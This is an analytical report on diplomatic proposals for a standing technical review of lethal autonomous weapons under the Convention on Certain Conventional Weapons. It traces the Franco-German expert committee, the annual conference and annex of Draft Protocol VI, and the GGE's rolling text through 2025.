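# Proposals for a standing technical review of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

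## How the Convention works and why its members want to track the technology

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty under which states ban or restrict particular weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Since 2014 its members have used it to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), meaning weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a human carrying out those tasks, but they have not agreed on rules for these weapons. They have argued mostly about whether to write a new treaty, and to a lesser extent about how to keep any agreed rules up to date. France and Germany proposed a committee of technical experts. Other states drafted treaties that included an annual conference, and later texts offered regular exchanges between governments and a definition that could be revised. All of these are forms of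 standing technical review, in which states regularly examine advances in weapon autonomy together to see whether agreed rules need changing.

### A framework with protocols attached

According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the main text of the CCW contains only general provisions, and the prohibitions are in separate protocols. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left after a war.

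Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), the formal text of the CCW, requires a state that joins to accept at least two protocols and allows it to add others later. Membership therefore varies by protocol. In July 2023 the CCW had 126 High Contracting Parties (the states bound by it); 119 had accepted the protocol on fragments, but only 97 had accepted the one on explosive remnants. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, put the total number of parties at 128 by November 2026. A protocol on LAWS would likewise bind only the states that accepted it.

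Under Article 8, any party may propose an amendment or a new protocol at any time. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, passes the proposal to all the parties and asks whether they want a conference on it. If a majority do, and they number at least eighteen, he must call one. Only states bound by a protocol can amend it. A conference on a new protocol is open to every state, and the protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it.

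A majority can start a conference, but for what follows the treaty has only the words "may agree upon" and no voting rule. In practice the parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if nobody objects, even on small matters. At the annual meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the parties returned to an earlier agenda because there was no consensus for the chair's revised version. In November 2026 a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening of the Seventh Review Conference, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. A standing technical review would need consensus when states set it up and, unless they agreed otherwise, again whenever they wanted to act on its findings.

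The parties examine the whole treaty at a Review Conference. Article 8 provides for one only if ten years pass without another conference and any party requests it. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the parties agreed at the first Review Conference to consider holding one every five years, and they have roughly kept to that since. They hold a shorter meeting each year between Review Conferences.

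### A group of experts on temporary mandates

Autonomous weapons came onto the CCW's agenda in 2013. In April of that year Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoriums and for a panel of specialists in law, robotics, computer science, military operations and other fields to propose a framework within a year. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) reports that Brazil and France then suggested that the CCW take up the subject, and that the parties agreed to an informal meeting of experts. They held three such meetings, from 2014 to 2016.

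In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference replaced these with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of state delegations, open to every party, and a delegation may or may not include anyone with technical training. The parties gave it ten days in 2017, but the first dates, in April, depended on whether the money had arrived by 1 March. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running summary of the talks, lists only one session for that year, five days in November.

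The parties have never made the group permanent. In 2017 they gave it ten more days for 2018 and required it to work and adopt its report by consensus. In 2019 it met for seven days. Its next mandate covered 2020 and 2021 and ended without agreed conclusions. The Sixth Review Conference gave it one more year in December 2021, and the group recommended its own continuation in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). It met for ten days in 2023. The parties did not grant a longer term until November 2023. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces that mandate, which gave the group ten days every year and made a report due at the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. The group's task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the parties left open whether the result would be a treaty.

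The best-known early result is a list of eleven guiding principles. The group affirmed ten in 2018 and added one on human–machine interaction in 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to LAWS, and humans stay responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The group later noted that the principles "may be further developed and elaborated", but set no date or procedure for doing so.

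### Why the rules might go out of date

When states banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used one, they could describe the weapon by what its makers designed it to do to the eye, and that description still applies. Autonomy is harder to define. In the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the group noted that autonomy is a spectrum, that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it, and that the understanding of it "changes with shifts in the technology frontier". Given the pace of development, the group doubted that physical performance or sophisticated targeting could be enough to define lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Delegations also disagreed about whether the weapons existed yet. Some held that current systems were outside the discussion, others that the systems in question already existed.

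The chair's summary of that year's talks lists nine descriptions of LAWS. One covers systems that operate without human control after activation and outside the chain of command. Another covers systems that enter a self-learning mode once launched. A rule based on the first description would not cover a weapon that its operator can still call back but that has changed what it treats as a target since launch. A rule based on the second would not cover a weapon that learns nothing in flight and picks targets from a very large stored list. States could spend ten years agreeing on either text, and by then it could be out of date because weapons had changed.

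The parties have acknowledged the problem several times. In 2016 they affirmed the Convention's "key role" in monitoring new weapons and the related science and technology. The GGE concluded in 2017 that it needed to keep potential military applications under review in its work, and in 2023 that any description of these weapons had to take future developments into account. None of these statements led to a permanent monitoring body. The CCW has a small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, but in 2016 the parties mostly asked it to encourage more states to join and to keep track of costs.

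Rules built around human control would leave states with much the same need to know what autonomous weapons can do. Many delegations in 2018 preferred such rules, partly because technical criteria date so quickly, and some thought IHL was sufficient without new rules. A rule that a human must control the use of force mentions no technology, so new inventions seem unlikely to make its wording obsolete, as they might a list of components. That probably reduces the need to rewrite the rules, which is an argument for managing without a technical review. But somebody still has to decide what counts as control when the machines change, for example whether an officer who has two seconds to approve a target chosen by software is controlling anything.

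### Weapons reviews and standing technical reviews

The word "review" has two meanings in these talks, and both appear on one page of the 2018 United Nations report. One proposal on that page is for a political declaration with elements of "technology review". Another concerns the "legal weapons reviews" that states carry out under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

A weapons review is a state's own legal check on a new weapon. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In 2016 the parties recalled this obligation and, in the same document, resolved to urge states that did not yet carry out reviews to begin, so practice evidently varied between states. Australia described its procedure to the GGE in 2018.

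Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy a drone that finds armoured vehicles by their heat. Its lawyers and engineers test whether the drone can tell a tank from a tractor, conclude that troops may use it only away from farmland, and file the result. Their review covers only one weapon and one state's duties, and other governments may never see it.

In a standing technical review, experts from many states would meet every spring to compare new technology with the agreed characterization, the GGE's working description of which systems count as LAWS. Suppose they learn one year that several manufacturers sell drones that keep training their own target recognition after launch, and find that the characterization assumes a fixed set of targets. They would report this gap to the parties, without deciding whether any particular drone is lawful.

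Delegations in 2018 stressed the value of sharing good practice in assessing autonomous weapons, but a government can explain how it tests a weapon without disclosing the results.

Proposals for a standing technical review vary a good deal, and four questions help to compare them:

- Who reviews? Diplomats can commit their governments but may not follow the engineering. For independent scientists it is usually the other way round.
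- How often do they meet? A review every five years could miss several generations of software.
- What can the review change? It might only inform a discussion, or it might lead to a new definition or a revised technical annex (a part of a treaty that holds detailed technical provisions and may be easier to update than the main text).
- Do its findings bind anyone? An expert report that states are free to ignore is much easier to agree on than one that alters their obligations.

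### What the existing channels offer

The CCW already has several places where states can discuss technology.

| Channel | Who reviews | How often | What it can change | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panels and working papers | Specialists whom the chair invites; states and organisations that choose to write | When a session makes room | Nothing directly | No |
| GGE | All parties, by consensus | Usually ten days a year, while a mandate lasts | Its own conclusions and recommendations | No |
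| Annual meeting | All parties, by consensus | Yearly | Agendas, budgets, the GGE's mandate | On procedure only |
| Review Conference | All parties, by consensus | Normally every five years | The Convention and its protocols, including new ones | Only for states that consent |

The expert panels came closest to a technical review in 2018, when the GGE's agenda had a separate item on potential military applications of the technology. Five professors from universities in Hong Kong, Britain, the United States, Belgium and Russia spoke in April. In August the speakers included an officer from West Point's robotics centre and a specialist from Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company. The group credited outside experts with keeping its discussions up to date with the technology, but acknowledged that it still had to find "ways and means to preserve this momentum".

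By 2022 the agenda no longer had the separate item. The mandate called for expertise on "legal, military, and technological aspects", but a single agenda item covered all substantive issues. At the July session the group discussed that item on Monday and Tuesday and spent most of the week drafting its report. The 2022 United Nations report lists no expert presentations, but the group held many of that year's meetings informally, and experts may have presented at some of them.

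Working papers are a steadier source. The GGE received fourteen in 2018 and ten in 2022. A few were technical, such as one from Estonia and Finland that offered a way of categorizing LAWS. But each paper sets out the position of whoever submitted it, and no one is responsible for checking the papers' claims against each other or revisiting them two years later.

At the request of the Fifth Review Conference, the parties used their 2017 annual meeting to discuss informally how the CCW might address developments in science and technology. Eleven states and one non-governmental organisation spoke, but Russia and China did not. For the following year the parties adopted a wider agenda item, "Emerging Issues", and invited papers on any issue states wished to raise. The annual meeting can be very limited, as it was in 2025. That September, three regional groups reported that they could not find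 a candidate to chair it. Uganda's ambassador eventually took the post on the understanding that the meeting would last one day instead of three, with no general debate. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil-society bulletin on the talks.

The Review Conference has the widest powers of the Convention's meetings but meets least often. The provisional agenda for November 2026 had no item on technology, though a state could have raised it under the general review of the Convention's scope and operation. The conference ended without agreement on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler reported. The parties to Amended Protocol II, on mines, hold their own conference every year. A similar conference on lethal autonomous weapons would need a protocol to attach to, and states have not yet adopted one.

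## A committee of technical experts: the Franco-German proposal

In November 2017, at the GGE's first session, France and Germany proposed that the CCW set up a body of technical experts as part of a package of measures. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a daily report on the talks, Acheson (2017) records that the two delegations thought a ban premature and preferred a political declaration (a joint statement of principles with no legal force), a code of conduct and the expert body.

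Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the proposal as a working paper titled *For consideration by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. The evidence for what the paper proposed is indirect, coming from reports of the debate and from an outline that France and Germany submitted in 2021. The outline refers to a "non-paper" (an informal diplomatic text) from the 2017 session, apparently the same document. The committee's task was to follow the technology on behalf of the parties. Its membership is less clear, but two delegations objected to a group of limited composition, so they at least did not expect it to be open to every state, as the GGE is.

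The declaration is better documented. According to Evans (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*, it would affirm that states wished to keep human control over lethal force. Kayser and Beck (2018) reported in *Crunch Time*, a survey of European positions, that by 2018 France and Germany were also describing it as a commitment to human accountability and to practical national measures. None of these accounts mentions a link between the committee's work and the declaration's wording, such as a duty to revise the declaration if the experts found that advances in weapons had made it outdated.

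### How delegations received it

Most of the debate was about the declaration. *Confronting reality* (Acheson, 2017) reports that the European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland gave it early support. The European Union's opening statement, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), also backed ideas that would help states "keep abreast of technological developments". A technical committee would fit that description, though the statement does not mention one.

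Acheson names four delegations that commented on the committee itself, though the reports are summaries, not full records. Latvia and Poland supported it and suggested that it report to the GGE, keep pace with technical advances and build up states' knowledge (Acheson, 2017, *In pursuit of the unizonk*). Cuba was concerned about a group of experts "limited in composition" and wanted the session's report to show that there was no consensus on the Franco-German ideas. Brazil shared the misgivings about membership but did not entirely reject a declaration. Japan called the Franco-German paper as a whole "persuasive and valuable".

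The objection to limited membership was serious. A committee of fifteen engineers could probably agree on a technical finding faster than a hundred delegations, but the states with the most engineers to send are often the ones building the weapons. Other governments would then rely on those states' account of their own technology. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, said that discussions must always take place in an open and inclusive forum. Draft Protocol VI, a treaty text other states proposed later, avoids the problem with an annual conference.

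The session's conclusions did not include the committee. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) lists the group's three agreed areas of work for 2018: characterization, human–machine interaction, and possible options for dealing with the weapons. Egypt, France and Italy asked that a draft paragraph welcome states' proposals more actively, but the chair said he did not want to refer to specific documents. *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2017) attributes the declaration's failure to the view of the United States, Russia and others that it was too early to negotiate one. Wareham adds Israel and the United Kingdom to the opponents of politically binding measures. The committee also needed consensus, and Russia rejected any concrete outputs, even interim ones.

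Later discussion focused mostly on the declaration. Belgium told the GGE in 2018 that the options in the Franco-German paper were the most realistic way forward. Germany listed its own options that year, including information sharing, mutual access to certain facilities, a code of conduct and better weapons reviews. Kayser and Beck do not mention the committee in their account of that list or of the joint Franco-German statements. The closest thing to it is in the chair's summary of the April session, which uses the phrase "technology review" in connection with the proposed declaration.

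In September 2019, foreign ministers from France, Germany and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration on LAWS at the United Nations (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Two months later, the campaign group Article 36 (2019) noted that France and Germany were presenting the GGE's eleven guiding principles as "a political declaration". The two countries had largely secured the declaration they wanted, but the CCW still had no committee of technical experts.

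### The 2021 outline

The two governments tried again in September 2021. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) is three pages long and has two parts, one for principles and one for national measures to carry them out. The principles are:

- International law, and IHL in particular, applies fully to all weapons, including lethal ones with autonomous functions.
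- The parties commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command and control.
- They develop and use other lethal weapons with autonomous functions only under certain conditions, including legal review, human responsibility and sufficient human control throughout the weapon's life.
- They adopt measures to reduce risks to safety and security.
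- They establish a committee of technical experts within the CCW to "monitor technological evolutions" in this area.

The second part of the outline mentions the committee again, under legal reviews, and encourages states to exchange information and good practices voluntarily "within the committee of technical experts as a confidence building measure". The committee would therefore have two jobs, which require different people. Engineers are needed to monitor technology, and they can rely largely on published research, company announcements and evidence from battlefields. An exchange about weapons reviews needs the military lawyers and testers who carry them out, and they can share only what their governments allow them to disclose.

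The committee's work on each job could help with the other. If reviewers from several countries reported that their usual tests do not work on a drone that keeps learning after launch, the committee would learn something about the technology that it could not easily get from a manufacturer's sales material.

France and Germany left almost all of the design open. The outline does not specify whether members would represent governments or serve in a personal capacity, how many there would be, who would choose them, or when they would meet. It does not require a report, so Latvia and Poland's 2017 suggestion remains the only one on record about who would receive the findings. It also does not empower the committee to recommend or initiate a change in the rules. If the experts found that the term "fully autonomous" no longer matched the weapons on sale, a state would have to raise the matter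 and win consensus for an amendment.

Some of this vagueness was probably deliberate, since the paper was an outline and needed the agreement of states that disliked even modest commitments. But some of its provisions depend directly on the state of technology. It proposes that states be able to examine a weapon's conduct after an attack, that operators be able to deactivate a weapon, and that a weapon deactivate or destroy itself if it goes beyond its mission without human approval. Each provision has an exception for cases where it is not technically feasible. If a navy could not recall an underwater drone in 2021 because no signal would reach it, the navy could use the exception, and might go on claiming it long after somebody had solved the problem. A technical committee would be the obvious body to check such claims, but the outline does not give it that task.

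### What became of the committee

On the same day, 27 September 2021, France also submitted *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) to the GGE on its own. It makes the same distinction between fully autonomous weapons, which states should renounce, and partially autonomous ones, which they should regulate through national policies. It does not propose a technical committee, and the only committee it mentions is France's own Defence Ethics Committee, whose advice informed the French position. The omission suggests that France could describe the rules it wanted without a technical committee. It does not show that France had changed its mind, because France was putting its name to the joint outline at the same time.

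In August 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) submitted a paper that reuses much of the 2021 outline, often word for word. It lists the conditions for using partially autonomous weapons in a similar order: compliance with law, human control, human responsibility and risk reduction. It omits the committee, which came next in the 2021 outline, and the encouragement to exchange information about weapons reviews.

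The seven governments did not explain why their paper left out the committee. They described the paper as a possible structure for recommendations and not "an already complete package", so they may have meant to come back to the committee later. They might have dropped it to avoid reopening the dispute about membership, or because one of the five new co-sponsors did not want it, but there is no record of either. The 2022 text kept two of the exceptions for measures that are technically not feasible, one on examining attacks afterwards and one on deactivation, but no shared body would judge what was feasible.

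The parties never created the committee. The United States suggested technical subgroups in 2026, a related idea with a different sponsor.

### The case for shared facts

The 2017 session provides a good argument for a standing committee. On the first afternoon, six specialists from universities and companies spoke about the technology. Russia argued that autonomous weapons were still too far from deployment. The panellists disagreed, saying that crude weapons that attacked a single category of person could already be deployed, but that a weapon able to comply with IHL remained far off. Two days later, Russia again said that states would not deploy autonomous weapons "any time soon", Switzerland said most people agreed that such weapons did not yet exist, and Algeria recalled an expert who had told the CCW in 2014 that they did. The panel had given a fairly precise answer, but nobody was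 responsible for turning it into a finding that delegations would have to accept or rebut.

A committee could not have ended that argument entirely. France, Germany and Russia wanted any definition of fully autonomous weapons to cover only future systems, while Brazil refused to exclude existing technology. The states disagreed about which weapons they wanted to regulate, and engineers cannot settle that for them. But engineers could have established what existing weapons do, which would have made it harder to present a preference about scope as fact.

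The exchanges on weapons reviews might also have built some confidence between states. In 2017 Switzerland pointed out that connecting an autonomous weapon to a network of older systems may affect whether those systems remain lawful to use, even if nobody has ever reviewed them as weapons. Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, asked how a review could cover a system that keeps learning after the review ends. Every state that reviews weapons will face these problems, and officials can discuss them without disclosing what their own weapons can do. Austria told the GGE in 2018 that national reviews were valuable but did not create a common, clear standard and were partly opaque. Voluntary exchanges would reduce that opacity only as far as each government chose.

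The committee also showed some promise as a compromise between supporters and opponents of a ban. A state could join it without giving up its position. Supporters of a treaty would gain evidence about the weapons they wanted to prohibit, and sceptics would get the firmer technical basis they said was missing. Russia had complained that the working definitions on offer were "theoretical, contemplative, and incomplete", and a group of engineers seems a reasonable response. Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which all wanted a ban, also showed some willingness to compromise, saying they could accept a declaration as an interim step. An essay for ECFR, a European think tank, described Germany's position as "aimed at pleasing everyone". But Russia would not accept any concrete result, and Cuba and Brazil disliked the committee's membership.

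### Whether monitoring would delay rules

A committee that reported every year that the technology was still developing could give governments a reason to keep waiting. In the 2017 records, delegations direct this kind of objection at voluntary measures in general, not at the committee. The Non-Aligned Movement said such measures could not substitute for a treaty. Algeria could not envisage voluntary measures without a treaty, but allowed that other mechanisms might follow a protocol banning the weapons. Uganda thought the experts already heard had provided enough information for a ban, and asked why states were not listening to them. It was one of twelve delegations that wanted the GGE to move from expert panels to policy.

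States had reason to suspect that a committee could be used to delay a treaty. Teicher reported that some already saw the insistence on a definition as "a sort of filibuster". With a committee in place, opponents of a treaty could have said that a definition must wait for the experts, who could always have found another development to study. Latvia, which supported the committee, and Japan, which praised the paper, are both on Acheson's list of six states that did not yet want to consider tangible outcomes, although Latvia also backed a declaration. But the reports do not show Russia or the United States, also on the list, backing the committee to gain time.

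The objection was stronger in 2017 than in 2021. Everything in the 2017 package was voluntary, so the committee would have monitored technology while states had no legal duty to keep their promises. The 2021 outline puts the committee after a commitment to renounce one class of weapons and a set of conditions on the rest, none of which has to wait for the committee's findings. This answers the objection well but not completely, because the outline does not specify whether the commitments would be legally binding. The renunciation would also have required little, at least of France, which had told the GGE in 2018 that weapons beyond human supervision or command had no military utility. The conditions on partially autonomous weapons would have demanded more, since they apply to systems that armed forces want.

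In 2022, France and Germany kept their substantive commitments but left out the committee, so its history does not support the fear that monitoring would displace rules. This is weak evidence about what a working committee would have done, because none ever met. Adopting a protocol first and other mechanisms afterwards, as Algeria suggested, would remove the risk of delay, but diplomats would have to write the protocol without the committee's help.

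## Annual conferences and an updatable annex: the draft treaties of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022, France, Germany and five other European governments left the expert committee out of their paper. The same month, eleven states submitted a three-page draft treaty that included a yearly conference. *Draft Protocol VI* would become the sixth protocol to the CCW. Seven of its sponsors were Latin American (Argentina, Uruguay, Ecuador, Panama, Costa Rica, Guatemala and El Salvador), and the others were Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Kazakhstan and the Philippines. Algeria had suggested in 2017 that a protocol come first and other mechanisms later, but the eleven sponsors put both in one text.

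The draft bans autonomous weapons if their functions are designed for attacks outside "meaningful human control" and their use does not comply with IHL. A government could argue that the word "and" limits the ban to weapons that meet both conditions. The draft leaves such disputes to consultation among the parties, so they would need a forum for those consultations.

### What Article 7 provides

Under Article 7, the parties would hold an annual conference on the operation of the protocol. Before each conference, they would send reports on their compliance "and other relevant matters" to the CCW's secretariat, which would circulate them. The parties could also add an annex of technical provisions on how autonomous weapons function, "to be updated on a regular basis".

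The draft does not connect these parts, but together they could work as a standing technical review. Suppose four governments report that their drones behaved differently after a month in service than they had in testing, because the software had kept learning. Other delegations read this before the conference, ask what the testers measured, and realise that most of their own governments never retest drones already in service. The conference adds a provision on retesting to the annex, and the next year's reports show which governments have followed it.

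Article 4 would supply some of the material for such reports. It requires a weapons review of any modification that changes a weapon's effects or use, including one that results from self-learning. It also requires states to be transparent about "all aspects" of developing autonomous weapons, including how they review them. But the next paragraph makes the exchange of information and good practices on reviews voluntary, and a government that wanted to withhold information would presumably rely on that paragraph.

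A conference of all the parties avoids the dispute over membership that the Franco-German committee ran into, but its delegates need not know any engineering. The draft creates no expert body and assigns no one to compare the reports. It also does not require the conference to examine new technology, so the parties could satisfy Article 7 by discussing only compliance and budgets.

Outside specialists might fill the gap, but Article 7 leaves participation to the conference's rules of procedure, which can be an obstacle in the CCW. Varella and Acheson (2023) reported in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* that, at the parties' annual meeting in November 2023, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including UN agencies and the Red Cross, and argued that they should speak only in informal sessions.

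The largest gap is the annex, which does not exist yet. The draft does not specify who would write it, how often "regular" is, or whether an update would bind a state that voted against it or stayed away. Unless the parties agreed on something simpler, they would probably have to use the CCW's ordinary amendment procedure, and states that did not consent to the new version would remain bound by the old one. This happened with the protocol on mines, which states amended in 1996. In November 2025, parties to the amended version were still encouraging states that had accepted only the original to accept the new one.

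### The precedent of the mines protocol

The sponsors took most of Article 7 from that rewritten text, known as Amended Protocol II. Its Article 13 has almost the same sentences on consultation, the yearly conference and annual reports, and the paragraph on reports in Draft Protocol VI even has quotation marks around it. The sponsors did not copy Article 13's list of tasks for the conference, which are to review the protocol's operation and status, consider matters that arise from national reports, prepare for Review Conferences, and consider the development of technologies to protect civilians against the indiscriminate effects of mines. The last task is narrower than a technical review of weapons, since it concerns protection and not new kinds of mine, but it does require the conference to consider technology, which Draft Protocol VI does not.

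The mines protocol also shows how a technical annex can have legal force. Article 3 of the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) requires weapons to "strictly comply" with the standards in the annex, and other articles ban mines that do not meet them. Some of these standards are figures that engineers can test a mine against. The main text, for example, prohibits anti-personnel mines that deminers cannot detect, and the annex defines a detectable mine as one that gives ordinary detection equipment a signal at least as strong as eight grams of iron would. For anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery, the annex allows no more than one in ten to fail to destroy itself within thirty days.

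Not every technical annex in the CCW works this way. The annex to Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, contains "voluntary best practices", according to the preamble in the UK government's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023). Draft Protocol VI does not specify whether its annex would be voluntary. A voluntary annex would be much easier to update, because a state that disliked a change could ignore it.

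In almost thirty years, the arrangement for mines has produced a steady routine but little revision. According to the CCW Amended Protocol II Annual Conference's *Draft final document* (2025), the parties met for one day that November, after a group of experts had spent two days preparing in September. Of 107 parties, 66 had submitted a national report, including China, Russia and the United States. Pakistan had not, nor had Costa Rica, Guatemala, Panama and the Philippines, four of the states that wanted annual reports on autonomous weapons. At least three governments withheld most or all of their report from the other parties. The conference asked the experts to find ways to raise the reporting rate.

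The experts' work on improvised explosive devices, the home-made bombs that insurgents often use, is the most relevant here. They exchange information on new types, including their triggers, main charges and detonators, but only voluntarily and within each state's secrecy rules. The secretariat keeps a compilation of guidelines on stopping the diversion of bomb-making materials and updates it as new information appears. This work is fairly close to a standing technical review, and it developed within an annual conference without a separate treaty mandate. The binding annex, by contrast, still has its 1996 wording. The conference's recommended agenda for 2026 has an item on improvised devices but none on technology in general.

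The precedent therefore supports the annual conference more strongly than the updatable annex. Parties can meet every year to exchange information about a changing threat with little difficulty, but they have not used these meetings to rewrite binding technical standards.

### Pakistan's case against relying on national measures

In March 2023 Pakistan proposed its own protocol in *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, which mentions a technical annex more tentatively than Draft Protocol VI does. The framework "could conceivably also require" such an annex, which states would negotiate in light of the prohibitions and regulations they had agreed. Pakistan did not propose regular updates, an annual conference or periodic reports.

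Pakistan argued that questions of compliance, and of whether IHL needs further rules, should not be left to national authorities alone. It considered weapons reviews and other national measures "useful but not sufficient", because other states cannot verify them and governments would not apply them consistently. It wanted the treaty to include provisions on compliance and verification, with voluntary transparency as a supplement.

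Pakistan's draft would ban weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain. If two defence ministries test the same drone and one concludes that its effects are predictable enough, the draft gives the other no forum in which to challenge that conclusion. The draft provides for oversight of suspected violations, possibly through internationally agreed measures, but by then somebody has probably used the weapon. This is a good argument for some kind of shared examination, although Pakistan did not propose one.

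### Whether rules about human control need updating

The main objection to an updatable annex is that well-written rules would not need one. The chair's draft of the *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) described international humanitarian law as independent of the technology used and called for a "technology-neutral approach" that considers the function a technology performs. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians whether the weapon is a rifle or a swarm of drones. A rule that a human must control the use of force would likewise apply whatever the weapon.

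Detailed provisions can also do harm. A manufacturer can design a weapon to fall just outside a technical description, and a government can cite its compliance with the annex when the question is whether an attack was lawful. A short rule about control is harder to evade in this way, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, also short, has needed no updates.

Sri Lanka (2023) used the same ban to argue the other way, telling the GGE in March that states would not have needed a protocol on blinding lasers if existing IHL were adequate for emerging weapons. That is a fair answer to governments that wanted no new rules, but it does not show that new rules would need regular revision. On that point, the laser ban supports the objectors.

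The better reply is that evidence that satisfies a neutral rule for one weapon may not satisfy it for another. The chair's draft required weapons to be "sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable and explainable", and "sufficiently" has no fixed value. For a missile that homes in on a ship's radar, testers can list the signals that will trigger it and try them. For a drone that recognises vehicles with a trained neural network, they can only test a sample of the scenes it might meet, and a good score in a desert may not predict its performance in a town.

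Systems that change in use make this harder. In a proposal to the GGE, the State of Palestine (2023) pointed out that machine learning may alter a weapon's targeting parameters over time, in which case neither its reviewers nor its users could reasonably determine whether it was lawful. Because a test result describes the weapon only as it was on the day of the test, states would need some shared understanding of how much a weapon can change before the result expires, and they would have to update that understanding as the technology changes.

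The same difficulty arises with human control. Under the Palestinian paper, a "nominal human input", such as clicking to accept a target without considering what it is, does not count as human intervention. Most delegations could probably accept that principle. But whether an operator has really considered a target depends on how many targets the software presents, how fast, and what it shows about each one, and all of these change with the product. Pakistan also noted that faster operations make a weapon's behaviour less predictable.

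Even texts built on human control contain provisions that could become outdated. The State of Palestine wanted states to avoid data processing based on machine learning in these weapons, because users may not be able to understand it. That was a reasonable precaution in 2023, but it concerns only one family of methods. Better tools for explaining those methods could weaken the case for avoiding them, and a future method might deserve the same caution but not be covered by the wording.

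The objection therefore holds for the central prohibitions, which can stay unchanged for decades. It is much weaker for the tests and operating conditions states would use to decide whether a weapon complies. An annex could usefully contain these, though for most of them voluntary guidance would be more realistic than binding figures, because a drone's error rate varies with weather, terrain and enemy deception, while eight grams of iron is the same in every minefield.

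### How the drafts fared

Draft Protocol VI reached the GGE at a bad time. The first session of 2022 opened less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and delegations spent two of its five days debating whether and how to meet. The chair then made the session informal, according to Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in a yearbook by the Swedish research institute SIPRI. In July Russia repeatedly raised points of procedure, sometimes with support from Cuba and India, which left much less time for the written proposals.

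*Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute, dates the draft to July and lists eight sponsors. El Salvador, Guatemala and Kazakhstan also appear on the version of 9 August, so they probably joined late. That version came after the year's last session. The comparison covers eleven themes, from legal reviews to the peaceful uses of AI, but none is about keeping rules up to date.

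The debate that year was mostly about whether rules should be legally binding. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States had proposed non-binding principles and good practices. Anand and Puscas note that the six also wanted these principles "kept under review" and elaborated by consensus. Some opponents of an immediate treaty therefore accepted the general idea of review, though they set no timetable for it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported that the six presented their text as the only one that could win consensus in the CCW.

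The GGE agreed on neither approach. According to Boulanin, most of the substance was cut from the chair's draft report in 2022, leaving a recommendation to "intensify" consideration of proposals the next year. In 2023, all eleven sponsors of Draft Protocol VI joined Colombia, Peru and the State of Palestine in submitting another paper. The chair's draft report that May suggested that states exchange best practices on weapons reviews, but included no annual conference or technical annex.

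Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, judged that the report the group finally adopted did little more than assert that states must comply with IHL. The ICRC (2023), the Red Cross body that promotes IHL, viewed the report more favorably and thought its non-binding structure could form the basis for new international rules. It thought these rules would have to be more specific and practical, and that states' own proposals could supply some of the missing elements. The parties gave the group its longer mandate in November 2023, and from 2024 delegations negotiated over the chair's rolling text instead of any one state's draft.

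## A revisable definition and regular exchanges: the talks of 2024 to 2026

In its 2023 report, as Digital Watch notes, the GGE called for any characterization of LAWS to allow for future technology, but it did not specify who should check this or when. Over the next three years, delegations tried to write a characterization that would last and to agree on what a state should do when a weapon changes after approval.

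The group worked from the rolling text, which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, first presented at the second session of 2024. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

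### The rolling text of December 2025

The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has no technical committee, annual conference or annex. It characterizes LAWS by their ability to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator. Paragraph I.1.C makes this description "without prejudice to any future understanding and the potential modification of this characterization", and allows some types of system to be excluded.

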